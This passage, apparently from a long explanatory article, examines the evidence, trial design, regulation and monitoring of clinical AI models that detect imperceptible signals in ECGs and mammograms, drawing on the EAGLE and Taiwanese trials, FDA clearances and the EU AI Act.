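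EAGLE had about 11,300 patients per group, which looks almost exactly right. But it randomised care teams, and patients of one team tend to have similar results because some teams order far more scans than others. Another patient from the same team therefore adds less information than a patient from a new one. To compensate, researchers multiply $n$ by the design effect,

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

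where $m$ is the number of patients per team. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is 0 if teammates' patients are no more alike than anyone else's, and 1 if every patient of a team has the same result.

The meta-analysis reduced EAGLE's 22,641 patients to an effective 12,216, which implies a design effect of 1.85. With 189 patients per team, that corresponds to a correlation between patients of the same team ($\rho$) of only 0.0045. Even this slight correlation nearly doubles the number of patients the trial needs, to about 21,100 per group. On these figures, EAGLE had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the rise it reported.

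Randomising patients avoids this drawback, but the same doctor then treats both groups, and what she learns from the alerts may change how she reads every ECG.

The Taiwanese team randomised patients but overestimated the rate at which usual care would find cases, assuming 3% when the actual figure was 1.1%. At that lower rate, the team would have needed about 16,000 patients per group, instead of 6,800, to detect the relative increase it had planned for. Small trials that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the effect, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant. The true benefit may well be somewhat below 36%.

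A trial needs far more patients to show that the extra diagnoses save lives. Suppose a model produces five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and one in ten of those diagnoses prevents a death. If 5% of patients would otherwise die during the trial, the death rate falls to 4.95%, and the formula gives about three million patients per group. Tsai and colleagues found no difference in deaths within 30 days, but their trial could not have detected a benefit of this size.

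Researchers can make the trial smaller by randomising only flagged patients. If 15% of these patients would die without the model and using it lowers this to 14.5%, the trial still needs about 79,000 patients per group.

### Atrial fibrillation and the effect of the monitor

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. It often comes and goes, so a ten-second ECG can look normal in someone who has it. In *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm*, Noseworthy and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads these normal-looking traces. They recruited 1,003 people with risk factors for stroke, used the model to sort them into high and low risk of atrial fibrillation, and had everyone wear a heart monitor for up to 30 days.

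The monitor found atrial fibrillation in 48 of 633 high-risk people (7.6%) and 6 of 370 low-risk people (1.6%). Both groups wore the monitor, so the comparison is a fair test of whether the model separates high-risk from low-risk people. Doctors would have to monitor about 13 high-risk people to find one case, compared with 62 low-risk people. The test did not require anyone to understand the model, because the monitor showed who had atrial fibrillation.

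The comparison with usual care is less informative. The team matched participants to similar people who had not enrolled. Over about ten months, doctors diagnosed 10.6% of the high-risk participants and 3.6% of their matches. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, a 2026 review, credits AI-guided screening with tripling detection. But much of the rise probably came from the monitor, which would find more cases in almost any group. The low-risk participants' rate also went up, from 0.9% to 2.4%, though that could be chance. Volunteers may also differ from people who don't enroll.

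*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2025 review, describes an English trial in which Hill and colleagues used machine learning to identify high-risk patients in six general practices and offer them tests. Doctors diagnosed 5.63% of high-risk patients in the screening group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those who took the test, the figure was 9.41%. Patients who accept a test may already have palpitations, so the 9.41% isn't a fair measure of what the screening achieved.

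Neither study counted strokes. Peter Noseworthy said in Medical Xpress' *AI-guided screening uses electrocardiogram data* (2022) that his group still had to show treating patients found by screening prevents strokes.

### A trial that counted deaths

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested whether using an AI model reduces deaths. The model predicts which hospital patients are likely to die. The trial included 15,965 patients of 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan, and doctors received the model's reports and warnings for a random half of the patients. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, writes that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before this one had aimed mainly to reduce deaths.

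*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group died within 90 days. That is one fewer death for every 143 patients, with a rough margin of error, calculated from these rates, of one in 77 to one in 1,000. Most of the benefit was among high-risk patients, whose death rate was 31% lower with alerts.

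Doctors received a warning that an ECG indicated a high risk of death, with a request to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions", as quoted in The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*. The warning linked to the trace and the prediction, so doctors could see how high the risk was, but it didn't include a disease, a treatment or a reason.

This is close to the evidence London asks for. It is strong evidence that the alert as a whole saved lives at these hospitals, but weaker evidence about the model. Flagged patients received more intensive care and the control group had no alerts, so alerts based on age and blood pressure might have done as well. A fairer test of the hidden signal would send the same number of alerts in both groups, using the model to choose patients in one group and a standard risk score in the other.

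The same doctors also treated both groups. If they shifted time from control patients to flagged patients, some of the difference between the groups would come from worse care in the control group. A hospital that switched on alerts for everyone would then gain less than the trial suggests.

One secondary result looks implausibly large. HCPLive (2024) reports that among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the alert group and 2.4% of the control group died of heart disease, a 93% reduction. The confidence interval is wide, from 44% to 99%, because there were very few such deaths. A warning message is also unlikely to prevent nearly all deaths from heart disease.

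### Patients who never get the confirming test

Verification bias arises when a model's output affects who gets the test that shows whether it was right. In an invented group of 2,000 patients, 100 have a low ejection fraction. A model flags 80 of those 100 and 190 of the other 1,900. Doctors then scan half of the flagged patients and a fifth of the rest, which is close to the proportions in EAGLE.

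| | All patients | Patients with a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Low, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Low, not flagged | 20 | 4 |
| Normal, flagged | 190 | 95 |
| Normal, not flagged | 1,710 | 342 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 91% |
| Specificity | 90% | 78% |

Calculating accuracy from the scanned patients alone would make the model appear to miss half as many cases as it does and raise twice as many false alarms.

The positive predictive value stays correct in this example because doctors choose patients for scans at random within each row, which real doctors don't do. In the Taiwan trial, among flagged patients who were scanned, 34.2% in the model group had a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% in the control group. The same model flagged patients in both groups, and randomisation should have made the groups alike, so the difference must come mostly from which patients the doctors chose to scan, or from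 chance. Doctors scanned only about 14% of the patients the model did not flag, so nobody knows how many cases it missed among the rest.

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing everyone, as Noseworthy and colleagues did, or at least a random sample of unflagged patients. If they scan one in ten unflagged patients and find two cases, the best estimate is that the model missed about 20. Comparing total diagnoses between randomised groups also works, because no one needs to know whether each flag was right.

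### Earlier diagnosis and longer life

Finding a disease sooner can look beneficial even when it doesn't help the patient. Suppose a cancer causes symptoms at age 67 and kills the patient at 70 whatever doctors do. If a model flags it at 62, the patient survives for eight years after diagnosis instead of three.

Overdiagnosis means finding disease that would never have harmed the patient. Suppose 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 40 of them live for five years. A more sensitive model also finds harmless tumours in another 100 people, all of whom survive. Five-year survival rises from 40% to 70%, but 60 people still die, and the 100 with harmless tumours may have had surgery they didn't need.

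This is a particular danger for a model that flags cancers before radiologists can see them. Doctors have no visible target to biopsy, so they may have to repeat scans until something appears, and it may be a tumour that would never have grown. Slow-growing tumours also give the model more years in which to catch them. A randomised trial avoids both distortions if it counts deaths among everyone randomised, rather than survival among those diagnosed.

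The Taiwanese heart trial provides some reassurance about overdiagnosis. The extra cases were mostly moderate, with an ejection fraction between 31% and 40%, and there was no clear rise in the mildest ones. But *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review from May 2026, finds that trials of ECG screening for structural and valve disease have led to earlier detection without reducing deaths or heart failure admissions, or even increasing the number of patients who start treatment. It advises against widespread use for now. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show such benefits. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports a lifetime benefit, but it comes from a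 simulation that started with EAGLE's results.

Acting on a warning can also fail to help patients. In a trial of 711 people with heart failure, nurses adjusted patients' diuretics when an implanted monitor signalled high risk. HealthDay's *Device-Driven, Nurse-Led Intervention Safe but Neutral for Heart Failure Outcomes* (2026) reports that this didn't improve outcomes. The treated group had more heart failure events and cardiovascular deaths, though that could be chance. Giving defibrillators to the patients that Obermeyer's model flags might also not help, and is still untested.

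### Correct warnings that look false

When alerts prevent deaths, the model that triggers them can appear less accurate. Suppose that 20 of every 100 flagged patients would die without an alert, and that alerts prevent about 31% of those deaths, as in Lin and colleagues' high-risk group, so that about 14 die. A hospital that checked the model a year later would see its positive predictive value fall from 20% to 14%, and might conclude that it had stopped working. Retraining it on the new records would be worse, because the network would learn to underestimate the risk in these traces. Hospitals can avoid these problems by continuing to withhold alerts for a random group of patients, but that becomes hard to justify once a trial has shown that alerts save lives.

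### The next hospital and the next patient

A positive trial tests one version of a model at particular hospitals, with doctors who agreed to take part. The benefit elsewhere also depends on things that have nothing to do with the model. Imagine that a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have undiagnosed heart disease. The model flags 80% of those, doctors follow up half of the flags, and treatment saves one in 20 of the people they diagnose. The number of lives saved is

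$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.80 \times 0.50 \times 0.05 = 4$$

At a second hospital the model is just as sensitive, but only 1% of patients have undiagnosed disease and doctors follow up a quarter of the flags, so using it saves one life.

An explanation of the signal would help to predict the 0.80. If engineers knew that a model relied on slurred waves, they could check whether the new hospital's machines smooth their recordings. They could also measure the loss directly by running the model on a few thousand of the hospital's stored ECGs with known ultrasound results. An explanation wouldn't show how much disease the hospital's doctors already find. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* describes a planned UK trial that addresses this part of the problem. It will randomise up to 200 practices in urban London and rural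 Wales and let clinicians use the device as they see fit. One of its two main outcomes is how often patients learn of their heart failure only when they are admitted to hospital, which matters more to them than the number of diagnoses.

A trial measures only the average effect across its patients. Lin and colleagues' result doesn't show which one patient in 143 the alert saved, or what saved her. A doctor who receives the alert knows that the patient is in danger but not whether to check her potassium, scan her heart or move her to intensive care. An explanation would help if it named a cause the doctor could treat, but a description of a wave in her ECG trace might not do that. The doctor needs an explanation less after an EAGLE alert, because a scan will show whether the patient's heart is weak and the doctor knows how to treat that.

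Researchers could test directly whether explanations add anything by sending some doctors an alert alone and others an alert with a reason. If the reason raised diagnoses among flagged patients from EAGLE's 19.5% to 25%, a trial that randomised individual alerts would need about 900 flagged patients per group. At EAGLE's rate of flagging, finding enough patients for both groups would take about 30,000 routine ECGs.

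## Approval and monitoring of models in use

Regulators have had no trials of that kind to guide them in deciding whether companies may sell these models. Companies in the United States already sell software that detects a weak heart from an ordinary ECG and software that predicts breast cancer from a screening mammogram. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allowed both onto the market. Its published documents on them cover testing at length but don't mention telling a doctor why the software flagged a particular patient.

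### Independent review in American law

The U.S. Code exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, under an amendment that Congress passed in 2016. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
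3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It enables her to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion in effect requires an explanation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, recommends that companies describe in plain language the software's inputs, general method, underlying data and validation results. The software should also show the professional relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data.

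In one of the guidance's examples, a program reads a patient's record and latest mammography report, then lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance. The FDA says the program still fails the fourth criterion, because doctors can't tell which information it considers, whether its development and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

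Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device, so the company has to satisfy the FDA instead of leaving each doctor to judge the recommendations for herself. American law therefore largely treats an explanation that doctors can review and FDA scrutiny as alternatives.

Models that detect imperceptible signals always need official scrutiny, however well they are explained, because they fail the first criterion. Even the retinal index with 42 measurements, which anyone can check, would count as a device if a company sold it to diagnose disease from photographs. The purpose also matters. Under the guidance, software that analyses retinal images to control entry to a building is not a device.

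Time pressure can also rule out independent review. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides by Faruq and Deoras (March 2026), gives the example of software that predicts deaths in hospital from nearly real-time measurements so that staff can step up care immediately. This software fails the fourth criterion. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse when they have no time to consider anything else. On this view, adding reasons to the Taiwanese mortality alerts would not have made them reviewable if doctors had to act on them at once.

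In its 2026 guidance, the FDA loosened one rule and no longer intends to regulate software that gives a single recommendation, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *Beyond Explainability*, an opinion piece by Hackstadt, an ethics intern at Santa Clara University, calls the exemption of some decision-support tools an ethical crisis. The 2026 change doesn't exempt programs that analyse scans or ECGs.

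### Evidence for the ECG software

Anumana's software screens ECGs for an ejection fraction of 40% or less. FDA (2023) cleared it as "substantially equivalent" to a product already on sale, Viz HCM, which screens ECGs for a different disease, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. The clinical evidence was the study of 16,000 stored patient records described earlier. Anumana had to show a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 80%, and the software achieved 84.5% and 83.6%. It had achieved 85.7% and 84.2% on the Mayo Clinic patients whom the company set aside during development, so it lost very little accuracy at other hospitals.

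The sample was less typical of the clinics where doctors might use the software. Every patient had an ultrasound within 30 days after the ECG, and doctors usually order one because they suspect a heart problem. As a result, 7.9% of the patients had a low ejection fraction. The FDA expects doctors to use the software for adults at risk of heart failure, in primary care and other settings. The table shows the expected results if only 2% of a clinic's patients had a low ejection fraction and the software were just as sensitive and specific.

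| Per 1,000 patients | FDA study (7.9% have it) | Invented clinic (2% have it) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with low ejection fraction | 66 | 17 |
| Flagged, without it | 151 | 161 |
| Missed | 12 | 3 |
| Positive predictive value | 30.5% | 9.5% |

*Calculated from the sensitivity and specificity that the FDA reports.*

The software missed more cases among younger patients, raised more false alarms among older ones, and did worst in underweight people. Anumana found no statistically significant difference by race or ethnicity, but Asian patients made up only 2.2% of the sample. That group would include about 25 people with a low ejection fraction, too few to measure sensitivity to within 14 percentage points, so Anumana could have missed a large difference.

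Doctors receive almost no information with the result. According to FDA's summary of the product's second clearance (2025), the software returns one of three messages for each ECG: low ejection fraction detected, not detected, or error. A patient just over the cut-off gets the same message as one far above it. Under the official instructions, doctors should combine the result with their own judgement and consider further tests after a positive one, and a negative result shouldn't rule out further tests for someone at high risk. Neither FDA summary mentions a heat map or any other explanation.

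The second clearance also extended the software to two more Philips ECG machines. The FDA summary mentions checks of the software and its labelling, but no new recordings from patients. The new machines belong to the same series as one in the original study, so they probably preserve the signal the software detects. But if one of them filtered it out, nobody could tell by looking at the traces.

Anumana may now update the model without a new application if it follows an FDA-approved plan. It must test each new version on patient data, at least 20% of which is new. Neither sensitivity nor specificity may fall, and at least one must improve, either in the estimate itself or in the lower end of its margin of error.

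This prevents obvious declines in performance, but a new version could appear better only because it was tested on more patients, which narrows the margin of error. If the test set grew by a quarter and sensitivity stayed at 84.5%, the lower end of the margin would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. Retesting the old version on the enlarged set would solve this problem. Developers who try many versions on mostly the same patients may also pick one that did well by luck. Any explanation researchers had worked out for the old version might not apply to the new one.

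### Conditions for the breast-cancer score

Clairity's software, sold as Clairity Breast and called Allix5 by the FDA, uses a screening mammogram to estimate a woman's chance of developing breast cancer over the next five years. Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* says the software uses subtle patterns that "may not be visible to the human eye". No similar product existed for comparison, so the FDA created a new device category and set conditions for every product in it (FDA, 2025).

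The company must test the software on patients whose data were not used to develop it and who represent the women it is for. It must report accuracy separately by hospital, demographic group and imaging system. It must also show that the score stays much the same when the equipment or the woman's position changes, which directly tests for some of the shortcuts described earlier. After launch, it must monitor the software's performance, look for the causes of any change, and tell users how well it currently performs.

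The FDA also requires evidence of calibration, which means that predicted risks match what happens. If the software gives 1,000 women a 3% risk of breast cancer within five years, about 30 of them should develop it in that time. The AUC measures only ranking, so software that gave every woman twice her true risk could still have a high AUC.

The conditions include a technical description of the algorithm but no explanation of a woman's individual score. The order also gives no accuracy figures, so it shows what kind of evidence the FDA wanted but not how good that evidence was.

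Two further restrictions limit the damage if the score is wrong. The software accepts images from only certain Hologic machines, and radiologists are supposed to consider the score only after they have finished reading the mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* contrasts this with software that helps detect or diagnose cancer. A score considered after the reading shouldn't lead a radiologist to see a tumour that isn't there or dismiss a real one.

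### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes two main groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products, including most diagnostic software, that already need an independent safety assessment under other European laws. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

Article 13 applies to both. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, here hospitals and clinics, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any capability to provide information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a company whose model lacks this capability would have little to report.

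Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. A doctor can always override an ECG alert, but if she can't see the signal the model detects, she can't tell from the trace when to do so. She has to rely on the model's error rates, the patient's other results and a confirming test. That may satisfy the article, but the question is open because these duties don't yet apply.

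*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but only of decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Diagnostic software is normally high-risk by the other route, as a medical device, so the right doesn't cover it. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes the right too broadly, writing that deployers of high-risk systems must give those affected clear and meaningful explanations, and that this would create a legal basis for patients to ask about AI-driven recommendations.

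Annex III includes a few uses in health care, such as deciding who is eligible for public health services, pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients. A hospital that used an ECG model to decide whom to treat first in its emergency department might therefore owe patients an explanation, while a clinic that used the same model to order ultrasounds would not. Article 86 requires only an account of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision, which the hospital could probably give without knowing which feature of the ECG the model had detected.

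Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, offers patients little more. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Ankolekar points out that most clinical AI falls outside it because a clinician formally decides. She calls this a paradox, since the human oversight that should protect patients also weakens their claim to an explanation. The paradox is sharper when the signals are imperceptible, because the clinician may be unable to perceive independently what the model detected.

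### Failures that clinicians don't notice

Hackstadt describes two well-known failures, though neither involved an imperceptible signal. In one, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended a drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, even though the drug was meant for cancer that had, and cited a study in support. Doctors could spot this mistake because they knew the state of the patient's lymph nodes.

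The other failure, which was harder to spot, involved a model for predicting sepsis sold by Epic, a health-record software company. According to Hackstadt, a 2021 investigation found that the model performed worse than Epic claimed, wore staff down with false alarms, and relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as orders for sepsis tests. Hackstadt says the model's opacity hid this circularity. An explanation would have helped, but a hospital could also have found the problem by checking whether the alerts came before or after the tests.

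An ECG model that had learned to recognise the machines used in intensive care would be circular in the same way, because doctors already know that patients there are very ill.

A model that detects a real signal can still cause problems when it moves to a new hospital. If an American hospital used the Swedish cut-off for Obermeyer's draft model, staff would notice the very large number of alerts, but they probably wouldn't notice if a model started missing half the cases. Doctors may also fail to act on correct alerts, as probably happened at times in the EAGLE trial. A hospital therefore has to track both whether the alerts are right and what doctors do with them.

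### Monitoring a model before the outcomes are known

Some evidence arrives on the day of the scan, while other evidence takes years.

| When | What a hospital can measure | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Share of recordings flagged or rejected, for each machine | Errors that leave these shares about the same |
| Within weeks | Results of confirming tests in flagged patients and in a random sample of the others | Changes too small to show in a few dozen tests |
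| After months or years | Outcomes compared with predicted risks | Problems with machines or model versions introduced since |

Suppose a hospital runs Anumana's software on 1,000 ECGs a week and normally sees 21.7% flagged, the rate in the FDA study. The standard deviation of that weekly share, from chance alone, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.217 \times 0.783}{1{,}000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

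If the hospital investigates every week in which the share is more than three standard deviations from normal (below 17.8% or above 25.6%), it will seldom investigate a change that is due only to chance.

If new ECG machines filter out part of the signal and the software finds only half as many true cases, the flagged share falls to about 18.4%, because most flags were false alarms and those continue. A single week would usually look normal, but over four weeks the limits narrow to between 19.7% and 23.7%, and the drop becomes clear. At the invented clinic where 2% of patients have the condition, the share would fall only from 17.8% to 16.9%, and the clinic would need about 18,000 ECGs to detect the drop. Monitoring the flagged share therefore works least well where the disease is rare. It also can't distinguish a faulty machine from a change in the patients.

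A hospital can test a new machine before relying on it. Staff could record 200 patients on both the old machine and the new one, and compare the software's results. They should also record some patients twice on the old machine, because two traces from the same person are never identical. The comparison shows whether the change of machine affects the software's results, and nobody has to wait for an ultrasound or understand the signal. It doesn't show which result is right.

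The breast-cancer score is harder to monitor. If 10,000 women have an average predicted five-year risk of 2%, about 200 should get cancer in that time. If the cases were spread evenly, the hospital would expect 40 in the first year, but chance alone could easily make this 27 or 53. After a year, staff could detect an error in the predicted risk only if it was about a third or more. After five years they could detect an error of about 14%, but by then the hospital may have new mammography machines and a new version of the software.

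Stored images shorten the wait to find out how well a new software version predicts cancer. A hospital can run today's software on mammograms from five years ago and check the predictions against which women later got cancer. It can't do this for a mammography machine it bought last month, because it has no old images from that machine.

The score may also affect the outcomes that the hospital uses to check it. Extra scans for women with high scores would lead to earlier diagnosis and overdiagnosis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Preventive treatment would make it look less accurate. To interpret the results, the hospital has to record what doctors did about each score.

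### Confirming tests and the cost of a false alarm

How much evidence a model needs depends on what happens after a flag. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged patient has the condition, $B$ the benefit of acting if she has it, and $H$ the harm of acting if she doesn't. Acting does more good than harm on average if $pB > (1-p)H$, or

$$p > \frac{H}{B + H}$$

The same flag can justify further tests without justifying an operation, as two invented ratios show. An ultrasound is painless and safe. If finding one weak heart is worth 30 unnecessary scans, scanning is justified when at least $1/31$ of flagged patients, or about 3%, have the condition. The share was well above that in the FDA study of Anumana's software, and would be 9.5% even at the invented clinic. An implanted defibrillator requires an operation and can give unnecessary shocks. If helping one person who would otherwise die suddenly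 is worth five unnecessary implants, the threshold is about 17%. Only 7.0% of the people whom Obermeyer's model flagged died suddenly within a year, and a defibrillator wouldn't have saved all of them.

A confirming test also exposes mistakes. If the ECG software wrongly flags a patient, the ultrasound shows the error within days, after an afternoon's inconvenience and perhaps some worry for her. The effect on the hospital is greater, because 151 unnecessary scans per 1,000 patients could delay scans for people who need them. When a confirming test is available, an explanation of the signal is helpful but not essential.

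No test done today can confirm a prediction about the next five years. A clear MRI scan after a high breast-cancer score shows no visible tumour now, which doesn't contradict the score. Doctors have to rely on the model's calibration and on evidence that acting on the score helps women. An explanation would be more useful here, because it could show that the score mostly repeats something the doctor already knows, or reflects a setting on the imaging machine. But an explanation that nobody has tested for faithfulness doesn't lower the risk of acting on a false alarm, and a hospital shouldn't accept weaker outcome data because of it.

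### What a doctor can truthfully tell the patient

Ankolekar suggests that an explanation for patients could cover what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives. A doctor can explain all of this even if nobody knows what signal the model detects.

A doctor could tell a patient flagged by the ECG software that it detected a pattern more common in people with weak hearts (a low ejection fraction), that she can't see the pattern herself and that the software gives no reason. She could add that about 30 of every 100 people flagged in the company's study had a weak heart, and that an ultrasound will show whether the patient does. The figure might be nearer 10 in 100 at a clinic with healthier patients, so hospitals should give doctors a local estimate. She should also tell patients who aren't flagged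 that the result is reassuring but not certain, because about 16 of every 1,000 unflagged people in the study had a weak heart.

Plain counts of people are probably better for patients than technical detail. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and warns that too much detail can lead patients to defer to the doctor.

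Some women will receive a breast-cancer risk score even though no doctor was concerned about them. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that patients at one site of a Boston hospital can request the score at a routine screening appointment. A woman with a score of 3% needs to know that about 97 of every 100 women with that score are expected not to get breast cancer within five years, and that the score doesn't mean the software has found a tumour. A woman with a low score needs to know that she should still go for screening. One danger the FDA lists for such software is that patients may treat a low risk as no risk.

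A woman may ask why her score is high, and her doctor will often find nothing else in her history to explain it. Applied Radiology reports that about 85% of women diagnosed with breast cancer have no family history of it, and that about half have no known risk factor. The doctor shouldn't guess at a cause, or offer a heat map as the reason if nobody has checked that it reflects what the software relied on. The doctor can say that they don't know what the software detected, or whether anything the woman does would change the score, and then discuss whether extra scans are worth having.
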